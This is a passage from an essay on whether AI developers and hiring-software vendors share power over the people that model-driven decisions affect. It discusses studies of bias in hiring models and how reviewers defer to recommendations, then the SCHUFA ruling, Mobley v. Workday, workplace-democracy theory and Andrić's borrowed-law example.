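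Presumably no developer wants the order of two files to decide who gets a job, and the vendor can cancel a preference for the first candidate by running every comparison in both orders. The preference for women is harder to interpret. It might come from training against discrimination that went too far, or from the data. The experiments measure what the models did but not why, so on their own they do not show which norms the developers chose.

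Their findings about race also conflict. Black men did worse in the scoring experiment, while Karvonen and Marks found a preference for Black candidates. The researchers used different models and different prompts, and either could explain the difference. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the numbers are a poor guide to how current products behave. The sensitivity to setting is probably the more lasting finding, because a result for one product may not hold for another built on the same model.

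Models also seem to favour their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found that language models preferred versions of CVs they had written themselves to those written by people or other models, even after controlling for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with CVs written by people. Simple measures aimed at a model's ability to recognise its own text cut the bias by more than half.

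An employer that changes only its model can therefore change which applicant it favours. Suppose a woman and a man have the same qualifications, but she polished her CV with the first developer's model and he polished his with the second's. She has the advantage if the employer uses the first model, and he has it if the employer switches to the second, though the employer may think it has only changed suppliers. Switching would do less to change the preference for women, which Rozado found in all 22 models.

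Two models could favour women by the same margin on average and still shortlist different women. To find out how many people switching models would affect, an employer could give both models the same 1,000 files with the same prompt and count the recommendations that differ. It should also run the first model twice, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Suppose the two models differ on 110 files, and the first model's two runs differ on 30. Then a good part of the 110 may be due to chance, and only the disagreement beyond that is evidence that the two developers trained in different standards.

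### How reviewers respond to a biased recommendation

A model's preference matters less if the people who read its recommendations correct it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people do this by asking 528 participants to choose among candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. The CVs were of comparable quality, and names and affinity groups indicated whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants saw no AI recommendations, some saw recommendations with no racial preference, and others saw ones that favoured one group. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them set the direction and strength of the bias.

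Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured a group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some could still be influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations about race and status beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not match the stereotype, but much of the bias remained.

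The participants had no career at stake and no colleague to answer to, and because the candidates were about equally good, they lost nothing by following the recommendation. A recruiter might resist more if one candidate were clearly better, and less if they had two hundred files to read in an afternoon. The experiment's great advantage is its comparison group, which showed what people chose without the biased recommendations. This let the researchers tell influence apart from agreement, which an employer usually cannot do from its own records.

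### Agreement and dependence

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications and its model recommends rejecting 700. Reviewers look at all 700 and overrule the model on 14. The follow rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewers accept, is therefore 686 out of 700, or 98%.

We cannot tell from the follow rate whether the reviewers defer to the model or read every file and reach the same conclusion. Critics of the company might say that the model makes the decisions and the reviewers merely approve them. But perhaps most of the 700 applicants lacked a qualification the job required, and any competent person would have rejected them.

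The critics need an estimate of what the reviewers would have done alone. If the reviewers would have rejected 560 of the 686 people whose rejections stood, the model changed the outcome for the other 126, or about 18%. If they would have rejected all 686, the model changed no outcomes, and if they would have rejected none, it changed all of them. The follow rate is 98% in all three cases. A high follow rate therefore does not show that the reviewers depend on the model, although a low one would at least show that they sometimes resist it.

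The same figures support a more worrying calculation if we assume that the reviewers, working alone, would also have kept the 14 applicants they rescued.

| Of the 700 the model recommended rejecting | Rejected with the model's advice | Kept despite the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone would have rejected | 560 | 0 |
| Reviewers alone would have kept | 126 | 14 |

Without seeing the model's recommendation, the reviewers would have disagreed with it about 140 applicants. When they saw it, they followed it for 126 of those, or 90%. The recommendation therefore changed the outcome in 18% of the rejections. A company could truthfully cite the 18% as evidence that its reviewers mostly decide for themselves, and a rejected applicant could cite the 90% as evidence against that. The 90% is more relevant to the applicant because it covers only the 140 people whose result could have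 been different, and the reviewers would have rejected the other 560 anyway.

The company cannot find the number 560 in its files, because nobody observed what the reviewers would have decided on their own. It can estimate the number by sending a random half of the files to reviewers without the recommendation and comparing the rejection rates. This gives a reliable average for a large group, but it does not identify the individuals whose outcome changed. Reviewers could instead write down a provisional decision before they see the model's, which would identify those individuals. However, this may also make reviewers more independent than usual, and so understate the model's usual influence.

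Even an exact count of 126 would not show how much of the influence was the developer's. Most of it might come from the vendor's prompt or the employer's instruction to look for a good fit. To find the developer's part, the company would have to rerun the process with the same prompt, files and reviewers, but with the norm in question removed or a different model. If 40 of the 126 would have gone through with another developer's model, then the choice of model mattered for those 40. The prompt, or a norm that both models share, might explain the other 86 rejections.

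The 126 rejections may have been correct. The model may, for example, have spotted forged certificates that the reviewers would have missed. Decisional weight measures influence over the outcome, so a model can have a great deal of it and still be right. The figures also leave out the 300 applicants whom the model did not recommend rejecting, some of whom may have got an interview because of the model.

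In the disability claim, the summary contained no recommendation to follow or overrule. To measure its weight, the agency would have to give some officers the summary and others the whole file, and compare their decisions. If officers who read page 71 usually allowed claims like hers, the summary carried great weight, even though officers in both groups decided freely on what they were given.

### When a score counts as a decision

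The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, a dispute about credit. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies lenders and others with information about people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA gives a person a score, which is the probability that they will repay, calculated from how others with similar characteristics behaved.

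A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only sent information to its contractual partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

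OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main law on personal data. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA's score was automated, but somebody else refused the loan, so it was unclear whether producing the score was itself a decision.

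The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that a credit score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It held that the score significantly affected OQ, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused loan applicants with insufficient scores in almost all cases.

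The judges were also trying to close a gap in legal protection. A person subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have had it. The protection would have failed because two companies had split work that one might have done alone. The claimant faces the same difficulty, since the agency may be unable to explain the model and the companies that could explain more have made no decision about her.

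The ruling had serious consequences for SCHUFA because Article 22 prohibits automated decisions in principle, whether or not anyone objects. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include a right to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the German law on scoring met these conditions, and noted that court's serious doubts.

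Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, explains that companies had widely assumed Article 22 would not apply to them if a human took the last step. Noguera says that a bank employee made the final decision about OQ's loan. The judgment does not mention an employee, but its reasoning would still apply if one made the final decision. Noguera expects the ruling to matter in insurance, health, housing and employment too.

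How much reliance is enough remains unclear. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a 2024 note by the law firm Bristows, concludes that service providers outside the credit business could fall under the ruling, but that a provider may escape it if its customer relies heavily on other factors. Bristows hoped data protection authorities would clarify what "drawing strongly" means. Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could count as a decision if a bank treats it as conclusive, but not if the bank treats it as one factor among several. Yet the scoring company has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision. American law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

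The evidence before the court was what the hiring example called a follow rate. Low scores led to refusals in almost all cases, but a bank with its own records might have refused most of the same people without SCHUFA. Near-perfect agreement between scores and decisions is strong evidence that a bank depends on the score if it knows nothing else about the applicant, because nothing else could explain the agreement. The evidence is much weaker if the bank has a full file. The court did not need this distinction to close the gap in protection, but it matters to anyone using the judgment to show that a scoring company shares in the power to refuse loans.

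SCHUFA calculated a figure about OQ from data about OQ, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model trained it before the claimant applied, and perhaps before she fell ill. The vendor's product applied the model to her file, so the vendor looks more like SCHUFA than the developer does. The summary also looks somewhat like a score, since the regulation counts an automated evaluation of someone's reliability as profiling. The ruling is about contracts with private parties, so extending it to a public allowance would take a further argument. But its central idea, that a company can make a decision about someone by supplying what another body will act on, does not depend on a contract.

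In February 2025, the same court returned to the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

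This kind of explanation could be more useful to the claimant than a description of how the model works. She could learn from it whether the summary would still have included the claim that her account was inconsistent if the two dates had matched, and whether it would have if the doctor's letter had been on page 1.

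## Employers: whether a hiring screen is a form of rule

A benefits agency rules the people whose claims it decides, so the question in the disability claimant's case was whether the AI developer also ruled her. It is unclear whether a private employer rules its job applicants at all. If it does not rule the applicants it rejects, its use of hiring software can hardly subject them to the company that trained the model.

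### The firm as a private government

A warehouse worker's manager tells her when to start, which shelf to go to and how fast to work, and can discipline or dismiss her if she refuses. When the same company rejects an applicant for her job, it only declines to make an offer and gives the applicant no orders.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Private Government* (2017) that firms govern their workers, and that this government is private in the sense that its subjects have no part in it. In Stehr's summary of her account, in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy* (2022), superiors can rule arbitrarily and do not answer to their subordinates, who have no right to appeal or to be heard. During working hours an employer can control what workers do down to the second. In some jurisdictions, notably the United States, it can also fire them for political opinions they express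 in their free time.

An old objection to the idea that employers rule workers is that workers can leave. González-Ricoy and Magaña answer in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm* that losing a job harms most workers enough to make the threat of dismissal real. They also imagine a rich woman who can move between European countries at no cost. Her ability to leave would not justify taking away her vote. By the same reasoning, a programmer who could quickly find another job is still under her employer's direction while she stays.

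González-Ricoy and Magaña say that the employer's power is distinctive because it assigns aims to people. A company whose factory fills the air with fumes limits, perhaps severely, what its neighbours can do with their lives, but it tells only its employees what to do, for about half their waking hours. Rejecting an applicant is more like polluting the neighbours' air. She can no longer pursue that job, but the company does not choose what she will pursue instead.

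### Whether applicants belong in the firm's electorate

People who want firms to be democratic usually assume that the workers should vote. Stehr asks whether anyone else should, and applies the inclusion principles to suppliers, customers, competitors and neighbours. The same principles can be applied to job applicants.

According to Stehr, on the legal account, a company subjects people to its rules through incomplete contracts. An employment contract cannot list every task in advance, so it leaves the employer room to give directions, while a contract of sale fixes the goods and the price and leaves the seller nothing to command. Some car-parts makers are in a similar position to employees, because they have invested so heavily in serving one manufacturer that it can keep changing its demands. An applicant has no contract with the company. The rejection also leaves her legal position unchanged,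 whereas the agency's refusal settled whether the disability claimant had a right to the money. Discrimination law gives applicants a right not to be refused for certain reasons, but the legislature made that law, and it limits what employers may do.

The coercion account gives much the same result. A manager coerces a worker when she threatens to sack him for disobeying and he complies to avoid it. A rejected applicant has nothing left to comply with, so the rejection doesn't coerce him in this way. Expanding coercion to cover any loss of an option would make it too broad, because the person who rents the last flat in a street would then coerce everyone else who wanted it. Stehr notes that a wide enough definition might also include customers who can no longer afford something after a price rise.

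Applicants have a slightly stronger case for being subject to rule under Beckman's account, which requires a claim of authority. Employers do make rules for them, such as a closing date or a ban on outside help during a test, and applicants are arguably subject to those rules for the length of the test. The standard by which a model scores their answers is different, because it guides the employer's choice among applicants without requiring them to do anything.

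An employer can also enforce its decision by having a guard remove a rejected applicant who turns up for work anyway. That makes the rejection binding in a weak sense, but the employer is only relying on property law, like the householder in Miller's example.

The all-affected principle is the most promising for applicants. Stehr adopts it for companies because they exercise so much power without formal authority over anyone. Apple, for example, had no authority over the Irish government but obtained an enormous tax break from it. Under this principle, a company's electorate could include the whole world, and Stehr accepts that applying it strictly would be an argument for replacing markets with democratic planning. González-Ricoy and Magaña think the principle already fails in simpler cases. If a workers' cooperative I had hoped to trade with chooses another partner, I may lose a great deal,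 but I have no right to a say in its choice. Losing a job to another applicant seems similar.

González-Ricoy and Magaña suggest counting only people whom a decision affects objectionably. An applicant rejected because of her race would qualify, but one who lost to a better candidate would not. Even for people who qualify, they generally prefer regulation to a seat on the board, and Stehr allows for regulation where voting is impractical. Regulation seems right for applicants, who have a strong interest in the rules of hiring and can pursue it as citizens through the legislature that writes discrimination law.

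### When the applicant needs the job

Comparing a rejected applicant to a disappointed trading partner may seem callous, because most applicants can't go without work. That need makes a rejection worse. It also gives employers power over applicants before hiring them, because applicants will put up with personality tests or questions about a gap in their career.

An employer's power over applicants can come close to command if they need work and one employer dominates. González-Ricoy and Magaña discuss a similar case, a market with a single large buyer that can dictate what its suppliers make and how. If a town's one big employer hired only people who had completed its own unpaid course and never belonged to a union, young people there would organise their lives around those conditions. There would be a serious case for calling them the company's subjects on the coercion account, though they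 still wouldn't count as subjects on the legal account.

The case depends on the company announcing its conditions, because people cannot follow a standard they do not know about. A preference hidden in a screening model can determine who gets an interview, but applicants cannot arrange their lives to satisfy it unless they discover it or guess it correctly.

The need for a job also has causes beyond any one company, such as how the state designs unemployment benefits. Some philosophers call an economic system coercive in itself if it avoidably leaves people with few options. González-Ricoy and Magaña reply that, if so, people's resulting claims to a say are against the bodies that make the system's rules, chiefly states, and not against individual firms. So needing a job strengthens an applicant's claim to good employment law, but it doesn't give her a vote in each company that turns her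 down.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether employment law applies to companies that sell hiring software as well as to the employers that use it. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. According to his complaint, since 2017 he has applied without success for more than a hundred jobs through software made by Workday, which sells personnel systems to employers. He applied for one job at 12:55 in the morning and was rejected at 1:50. Another job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing very similar work as a contractor.

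Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers. A judge dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Judge Rita Lin ruled on the rewritten complaint in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), signed on 12 July. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim.

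Federal discrimination law applies to employers, which it defines to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers have handed it a function they traditionally perform themselves. Rejecting applicants is one of these functions, and Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in deciding who went forward, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. It made no difference that software did the work. Otherwise, a firm that would be liable for calculating unequal pensions for women by hand could escape liability by selling the employer a program that did the same.

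Lin asked Workday's lawyers to suppose that a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's counsel agreed that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. So unless the vendor were liable, nobody would be. Lin, like the European judges in the SCHUFA case, was closing a legal gap that opens when two companies divide one task.

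Under the order, a spreadsheet's maker is not an employer's agent just because the employer uses the spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and then rejects everyone over forty. Lin also dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally. Workday was not an employment agency because it does not find candidates for employers. Mobley could continue with claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. The claim only had to be plausible, so he did not have to rule out other possible explanations for a hundred rejections, such as large numbers of applicants for the same jobs.

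In May 2025, the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of a group. The group covers people aged forty and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected them automatically. One Workday tool compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the parties to decide which results count as a recommendation. For now, members of the group receive notice and can choose to join the claim. Workday can ask the court to break up the group once there is more evidence.

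The size of the group is easy to exaggerate. Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday" in the period. That figure counts applications rather than people, and Lin called it a rough estimate that did not account for the limits in the group's definition. Employers can also switch off the AI features, and applying to one that did so does not place a person in the group.

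Lin held that the members had enough in common regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations. The injury they allege is having to compete on unequal terms. A runner made to start five metres behind the others has a complaint even if she would have lost anyway. The applicants can therefore ask the court to stop the practice without first measuring how often it changed an outcome, although claims for money may depend on their individual qualifications.

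The court has made several further rulings in 2026. On 6 March, Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Workday had argued that an earlier decision allowing such claims relied on the kind of deference to federal agencies that the Supreme Court ended in 2024, but HR Dive reports that Lin found the earlier decision still stood. Lin also dismissed claims under California law because the complaint did not connect the applicants to California, but gave them a chance to supply the missing facts, as the employment lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

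They did, and on 22 June Lin let those claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the new complaint described Workday designing and running its tools from its California headquarters, which was enough for the claims to proceed even for applicants who live elsewhere. Workday had argued that an agent can be liable only if its customers are. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. Lin also struck out the applicants' theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff, but only because they had added it without permission.

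In May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. The data was privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman and colleagues in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The applicants will need other evidence of how the tools treat different groups. In July, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that Workday could not immediately appeal the ruling on age claims.

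No court has decided that Workday's tools discriminate or that Workday is liable. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, wrote in July that the case was far from a final decision on the merits. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its tools look only at job qualifications, and that its customers keep full control of their hiring. The 2024 order established only that Workday would be the employers' agent if the allegations were true, although Whiteford's *Employment Law Update* says the judge held that Workday acted as their agent.

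### From a plain tool to an automatic rejection

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, proposes a scale for deciding which vendors are agents. A company that supplies a database of candidates, with no scoring or filtering, is at the bottom and is not an agent. A vendor whose software rejects people before anyone at the employer has seen their files is at the top. Vendors that make recommendations fall in between. Chang counts such a vendor as an agent if recruiters approve its recommendations more or less automatically, but not if recruiters treat them as one consideration among several.

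Chang puts Workday at the top. Workday says its AI cannot reject anyone without some involvement by the employer. If so, Workday would belong in the middle, where the evidence is harder to interpret. Chang treats a recommendation that recruiters almost never override as equivalent to an automatic rejection. But the fact that recruiters usually follow the model's recommendations does not by itself show that they depend on it.

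The scale measures how much an employer has handed over, but agency also requires that the agent act under the principal's control. Chang relies here on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. Employers usually cannot inspect a vendor's algorithm, let alone direct it, but Chang answers that a right of control is enough, even if unused. A professional can be a client's agent even when the client cannot dictate the professional's judgment. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. The power to audit is less secure because, according to Whiteford, vendors' contracts typically restrict audits of their algorithms. The power to cancel or switch off is firmer, and may be enough to satisfy agency law.

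Chang also argues that a developer that publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run the model on their own computers, is not the agent of an employer that downloads them. The employer has not asked the developer to do anything, and the developer has not agreed to act for the employer. This seems right under agency law, but it has an odd result. Two applicants could be rejected because of the same model norm, one by a company that bought a screening service and the other by a company that built its own from published weights. The first could sue the service's vendor, but the second could sue only the employer.

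A developer that sells a vendor access to a general-purpose model is harder to classify. Unlike a spreadsheet maker, the developer has supplied its own standards for judging people. But the employer gave the screening work to the vendor, and the developer may not know the employer exists.

California's regulations, in force since October 2025, define an agent as "any person acting on behalf of an employer, directly or indirectly", to carry out a function employers traditionally perform, including by means of an automated decision system. The word "indirectly" could cover a company further up the deployment chain, but only if it acts on an employer's behalf, which is a strained description of training a general-purpose model. Chang counts the agreement between these regulations, Lin's orders and the applicants' latest complaint as strong evidence that the theory is sound, because three independent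 drafters arrived at it, but the drafters were hardly independent. California finalised its text after Lin's 2024 order, which Chang says it closely tracks, and the applicants' lawyers naturally adopted a theory that the judge had already accepted.

Another lawsuit avoids the question of agency. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, job applicants are suing a vendor under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on reports about consumers, and a similar California law. They say Eightfold collected data on more than a billion workers and scored applicants from zero to five without telling them. If the scores are consumer reports, people have a right to know about them, see them and dispute errors.

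Chang connects this choice of law to Eightfold's place on the scale, saying that Eightfold only makes recommendations for recruiters to review. But Whiteford reports an allegation that low-scoring applicants were discarded before any human looked at them, which would put Eightfold near the top. A simpler explanation is that credit-reporting law does not require the applicants to prove discrimination. Their claim is also closer to what the disability claimant might want, which is to learn what the summary left out while she can still correct it.

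### Answerable without ruling

If Mobley wins, Workday will be liable to applicants for what its software did to them, but that would not mean that Workday rules them. A letting agent who turns tenants away because of their race breaks the law, and the tenants may be able to sue the agent as well as the landlord. But the agent was letting the flats on the landlord's behalf, and we would not ordinarily say that the agent governed the tenants.

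The comparison fits less well when the principal knows little about what its agent is doing. Lin gave loose control as one reason for holding vendors separately liable. An employer closely controls its own supervisors, so suing them as well adds little, but nobody had alleged that Workday's customers controlled its tools as tightly. Yet the looser the control, the less the vendor looks like the employer's agent and the more it looks like a body that sets its own standards. The vendor can still be an agent in law, because agency law requires only a modest right of control. The question of rule depends on whether an employer that never uses that right is still in charge, and the answer affects whether a vendor or developer shares in the employer's power.

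In hiring, however, employers have little rule over applicants to share. They can refuse to make an offer, and they can delegate that decision to a vendor, but they have no further authority over applicants to delegate. The applicants are suing only for money and an order to stop the discrimination, and they could win both without gaining any say in what the next version of the software counts as a good match.

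Employees are in a different position. Lin warned that employers could also hand over firing, promotion and pay to software. Suppose the warehouse company lets a model set the pace of work and choose whom to dismiss. The worker who has to keep up is under the firm's authority, and the vendor would be exercising some of it, much as a line manager does. If she and her colleagues are entitled to a say in the firm's rules, they have a good case for a say in which model it uses and how it instructs the model. Their vote would bind the firm, but it would bind the vendor only as far as the contract allows, and the developer might never hear of it.

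## Borrowed rules: whether their author governs those they bind

A developer could accept that employees and citizens deserve a say in how institutions use its model, but deny that it owes them a similar say itself. It could argue that people who write a rule do not govern everyone who later borrows it. Andrić makes the best case for this view with an example about traffic law in two invented countries.

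### Bureaucracia and Lazyland

Bureaucracia has a detailed Traffic Law, which covers everything from which side of the road people drive on to what the signs look like. Lazyland admires this law and wants to avoid writing its own, so it passes a Law of Traffic Rules, which states only that Bureaucracia's Traffic Law is valid in Lazyland. This is a norm of referral, a rule that gives force to another body's rules by pointing to them, without appointing that body to legislate. Bureaucracia later considers adding a highway speed limit, which Lazylanders would also have to obey. They strongly oppose it and want to vote on it.

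Andrić expects most people to deny the Lazylanders a vote in Bureaucracia and argues that they would be right. Democracy is government of a people by the same people. When the Bureaucracians decide how fast to drive, they govern themselves and do not claim to govern anyone in Lazyland. The speed limit will bind the Lazylanders, but only because they chose to adopt whatever traffic law Bureaucracia has. They should have a vote on their own Law of Traffic Rules, and if they dislike its results they can repeal it. Giving them a vote in Bureaucracia as well would damage the Bureaucracians' democracy, because outsiders would help decide the law for Bureaucracia's own roads.

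Andrić compares this to two people buying hats. One is choosing between a red hat and a blue one. The other has resolved to copy all of the first person's decisions, but would prefer blue. The first person is free to ignore that preference.

Andrić insists that the Traffic Law binds the Lazylanders and uses the case against the all-subjected principle. If everyone a decision legally binds should have a say in it, the Lazylanders should vote on the speed limit, which Andrić considers the wrong result. By the same reasoning, even if the disability claimant could show that a developer's norm legally bound her, she might still have no claim to a say in it.

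One could keep the principle by adopting Beckman's account, on which people are subject only to a body that claims authority over them. Bureaucracia claims none over the Lazylanders, so they are not its subjects and get no vote. One could also restrict the principle to people whom a state's decisions normally bind. Andrić rejects this second version because it would also deny the Lazylanders a say if Bureaucracia imposed a single law on them by force.

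### Whether the borrowed law really binds

Gustaf Arrhenius suggested to Andrić that only Lazyland's own law binds the Lazylanders. On this view, Bureaucracia's law supplies the content, much as a court can use a dictionary to find what a word in a statute means. Andrić replies that this confuses a source of law with a source for interpreting it. A lawyer in Lazyland would not doubt that the Traffic Law is binding there, because the Law of Traffic Rules makes it so.

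Legal practice supports Andrić on this. American federal agencies often adopt technical standards that industry groups wrote. They do this through incorporation by reference, in which the agency's rule identifies a document without reprinting it. Bremer (2022), a guide for law teachers, explains that the document becomes part of the rule and is therefore binding law.

A related objection is that a Lazylander who speeds would break two laws with one wrong act. Andrić is willing to accept this, but the two laws still form a single command, because the Traffic Law specifies what drivers must do and the Law of Traffic Rules requires drivers in Lazyland to do it.

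Defenders of the principle could also concede that the Traffic Law binds the Lazylanders but say that only direct binding counts. Andrić answers that a judge's sentence binds the convicted person only because another law empowers the judge to pass it, yet nobody thinks this frees sentencing from the need for democratic authority. An unbroken chain of authorisation must run from the voters through the legislature to the judge. This reply helps the claimant, because a developer cannot then dismiss her claim merely by pointing out that its norms reach her through an agency.

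But if voters can authorise a judge without voting on each sentence, perhaps the Lazylanders have authorised the Bureaucracians in the same way. The arrangement would then satisfy the principle even though the Lazylanders have no vote on the speed limit, and Andrić's case would no longer count against the principle.

To block this move, Andrić distinguishes norms of referral from authorising norms, which empower someone to decide. People whom the law authorises normally have specified rights and duties, and the state can hold them responsible for abusing their powers. The Law of Traffic Rules gives the Bureaucracians no rights or duties, and Lazyland has no jurisdiction over them. The Law of Traffic Rules would also be harder to defend as an authorisation. A judge applies existing law, but the Bureaucracians could put anything they liked into the Traffic Law, and people with that much power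 over the Lazylanders ought to be their elected representatives. Lazyland's constitution might also set conditions for authorising norms that the Law of Traffic Rules fails to meet. It would then be invalid as an authorisation but could still be valid as a referral.

The law recognises this distinction, but the point about elections could also be used against Andrić. The referral has the same practical effect as the authorisation would, since whatever the Bureaucracians put into their Traffic Law becomes law in Lazyland. If that effect is objectionable when Lazyland appoints the Bureaucracians, it is not obvious why it becomes harmless when Lazyland only points to their law. Andrić's best answer depends on the facts that the Bureaucracians are busy with their own roads and that the Lazylanders can stop copying them whenever they like. These facts may not hold for AI.

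### When the author's police enforce the rule

The original case is not a counterexample to the coercion account, at least on a charitable reading. Bureaucracia made the Traffic Law, but only Lazyland coerces Lazyland's drivers. Andrić therefore extends the story so that the two countries agree to have Bureaucracian police patrol Lazyland's highways and fine drivers who break the law. Now the state that made the law also enforces it against the Lazylanders, so the coercion account implies that they should have a vote on the speed limit.

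One could object that the officers are enforcing only Lazyland's law, since the Traffic Law is valid in Lazyland only because Lazyland's law makes it valid. But the Traffic Law is valid in Bureaucracia only because Bureaucracia's constitution makes it valid. By the same reasoning, the police there would be enforcing only the constitution, and on the coercion account the Bureaucracians would have no claim to vote on their own Traffic Law. Andrić takes this to refute the objection.

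Andrić still denies the Lazylanders a vote, for much the same reason as before: they agreed to have the foreign officers on their roads. Andrić accepts that a people may lose something democratically when it lets foreigners write and police its rules. But the Lazylanders imposed that loss on themselves and can end it by repealing the law and cancelling the agreement. The loss gives them no right to reduce the Bureaucracians' control over their own traffic. If Bureaucracia had declared its law valid in Lazyland and sent officers there uninvited, it would have been governing the Lazylanders and they would have been entitled to a say.

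People at an immigration authority's automatic gates could say that the company running the gates is coercing them. On Andrić's argument, this would not entitle them to a vote on how the company trains its model, provided they had a part in the decision to hire it. Most people whom a border gate turns back had no part in that decision.

### A rule made for sale

Bureaucracia writes its traffic law for its own roads, whereas a developer trains a model for other people to use and charges them for it. Nobody at the company has the model check their account of when an illness began. One of Andrić's reasons for refusing outsiders a vote therefore does not apply, because an organisation of disabled people that helped decide how the model treats changed dates would not be interfering with a group governing itself. The company may have other grounds for excluding outsiders, such as its property rights,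 but they need a separate defence.

Even if an argument against a vote fails, we still need a reason to grant one. Suppose Bureaucracia had no roads and wrote traffic codes only to sell to other countries. The fee by itself seems to matter little, since a law firm paid to draft a bill for a legislature doesn't govern the country as a result. But the firm follows instructions, and the legislators can read the draft before they vote. If the buyer never reads the code and the seller can revise it after the sale, the seller has much more control over what happens on the buyer's roads.

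The exporter also has less excuse for ignoring foreigners. The original Bureaucracians were thinking about their own journeys, but the exporter's whole business is writing rules for strangers. It still claims no right to their obedience, so on Beckman's account it does not rule them, yet it knowingly chooses standards for them. A developer that markets its model to benefits agencies is in much the same position. The comparison is weaker for a developer whose model reached the agency through a vendor without the developer's knowledge.

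Because the agency pays, it also has influence that Lazyland lacked. It can refuse to renew its contract until the developer or vendor corrects the treatment of changed dates. The claimant may do better by pressing the agency to do this than by asking for a vote in a company that does not know of her.

### People who did not choose to borrow

For simplicity, Andrić assumes that everyone who lives in Lazyland is a citizen and that none of them are children or felons. Everyone the borrowed law binds can therefore vote on whether to borrow it. The vote doesn't have to be unanimous, because a Lazylander who voted against the Law of Traffic Rules still took part in the decision.

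The disability claimant is in a similar position if her legislature approved the agency's use of the model, or at least knows about it and could stop it. The connection is much weaker if a purchasing officer chose the product and nobody told the legislature. Job applicants usually have no such connection. The employer chose the screening software without involving them, so it would be false to say they imposed the model's standards on themselves.

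But this does not automatically give them a claim against the developer. Suppose the person who copies the neighbour's hats is a father buying for his son, who hates red. The son did not choose the copying and cannot stop it. He has a fair complaint against his father, but not against the neighbour, who only bought a hat. If the neighbour instead owns a hat shop and knows that the father always buys whatever is in the window, the neighbour bears some responsibility for what the son wears. Even then, most people would want the neighbour to stock a blue hat rather than give the son a vote on the window display.

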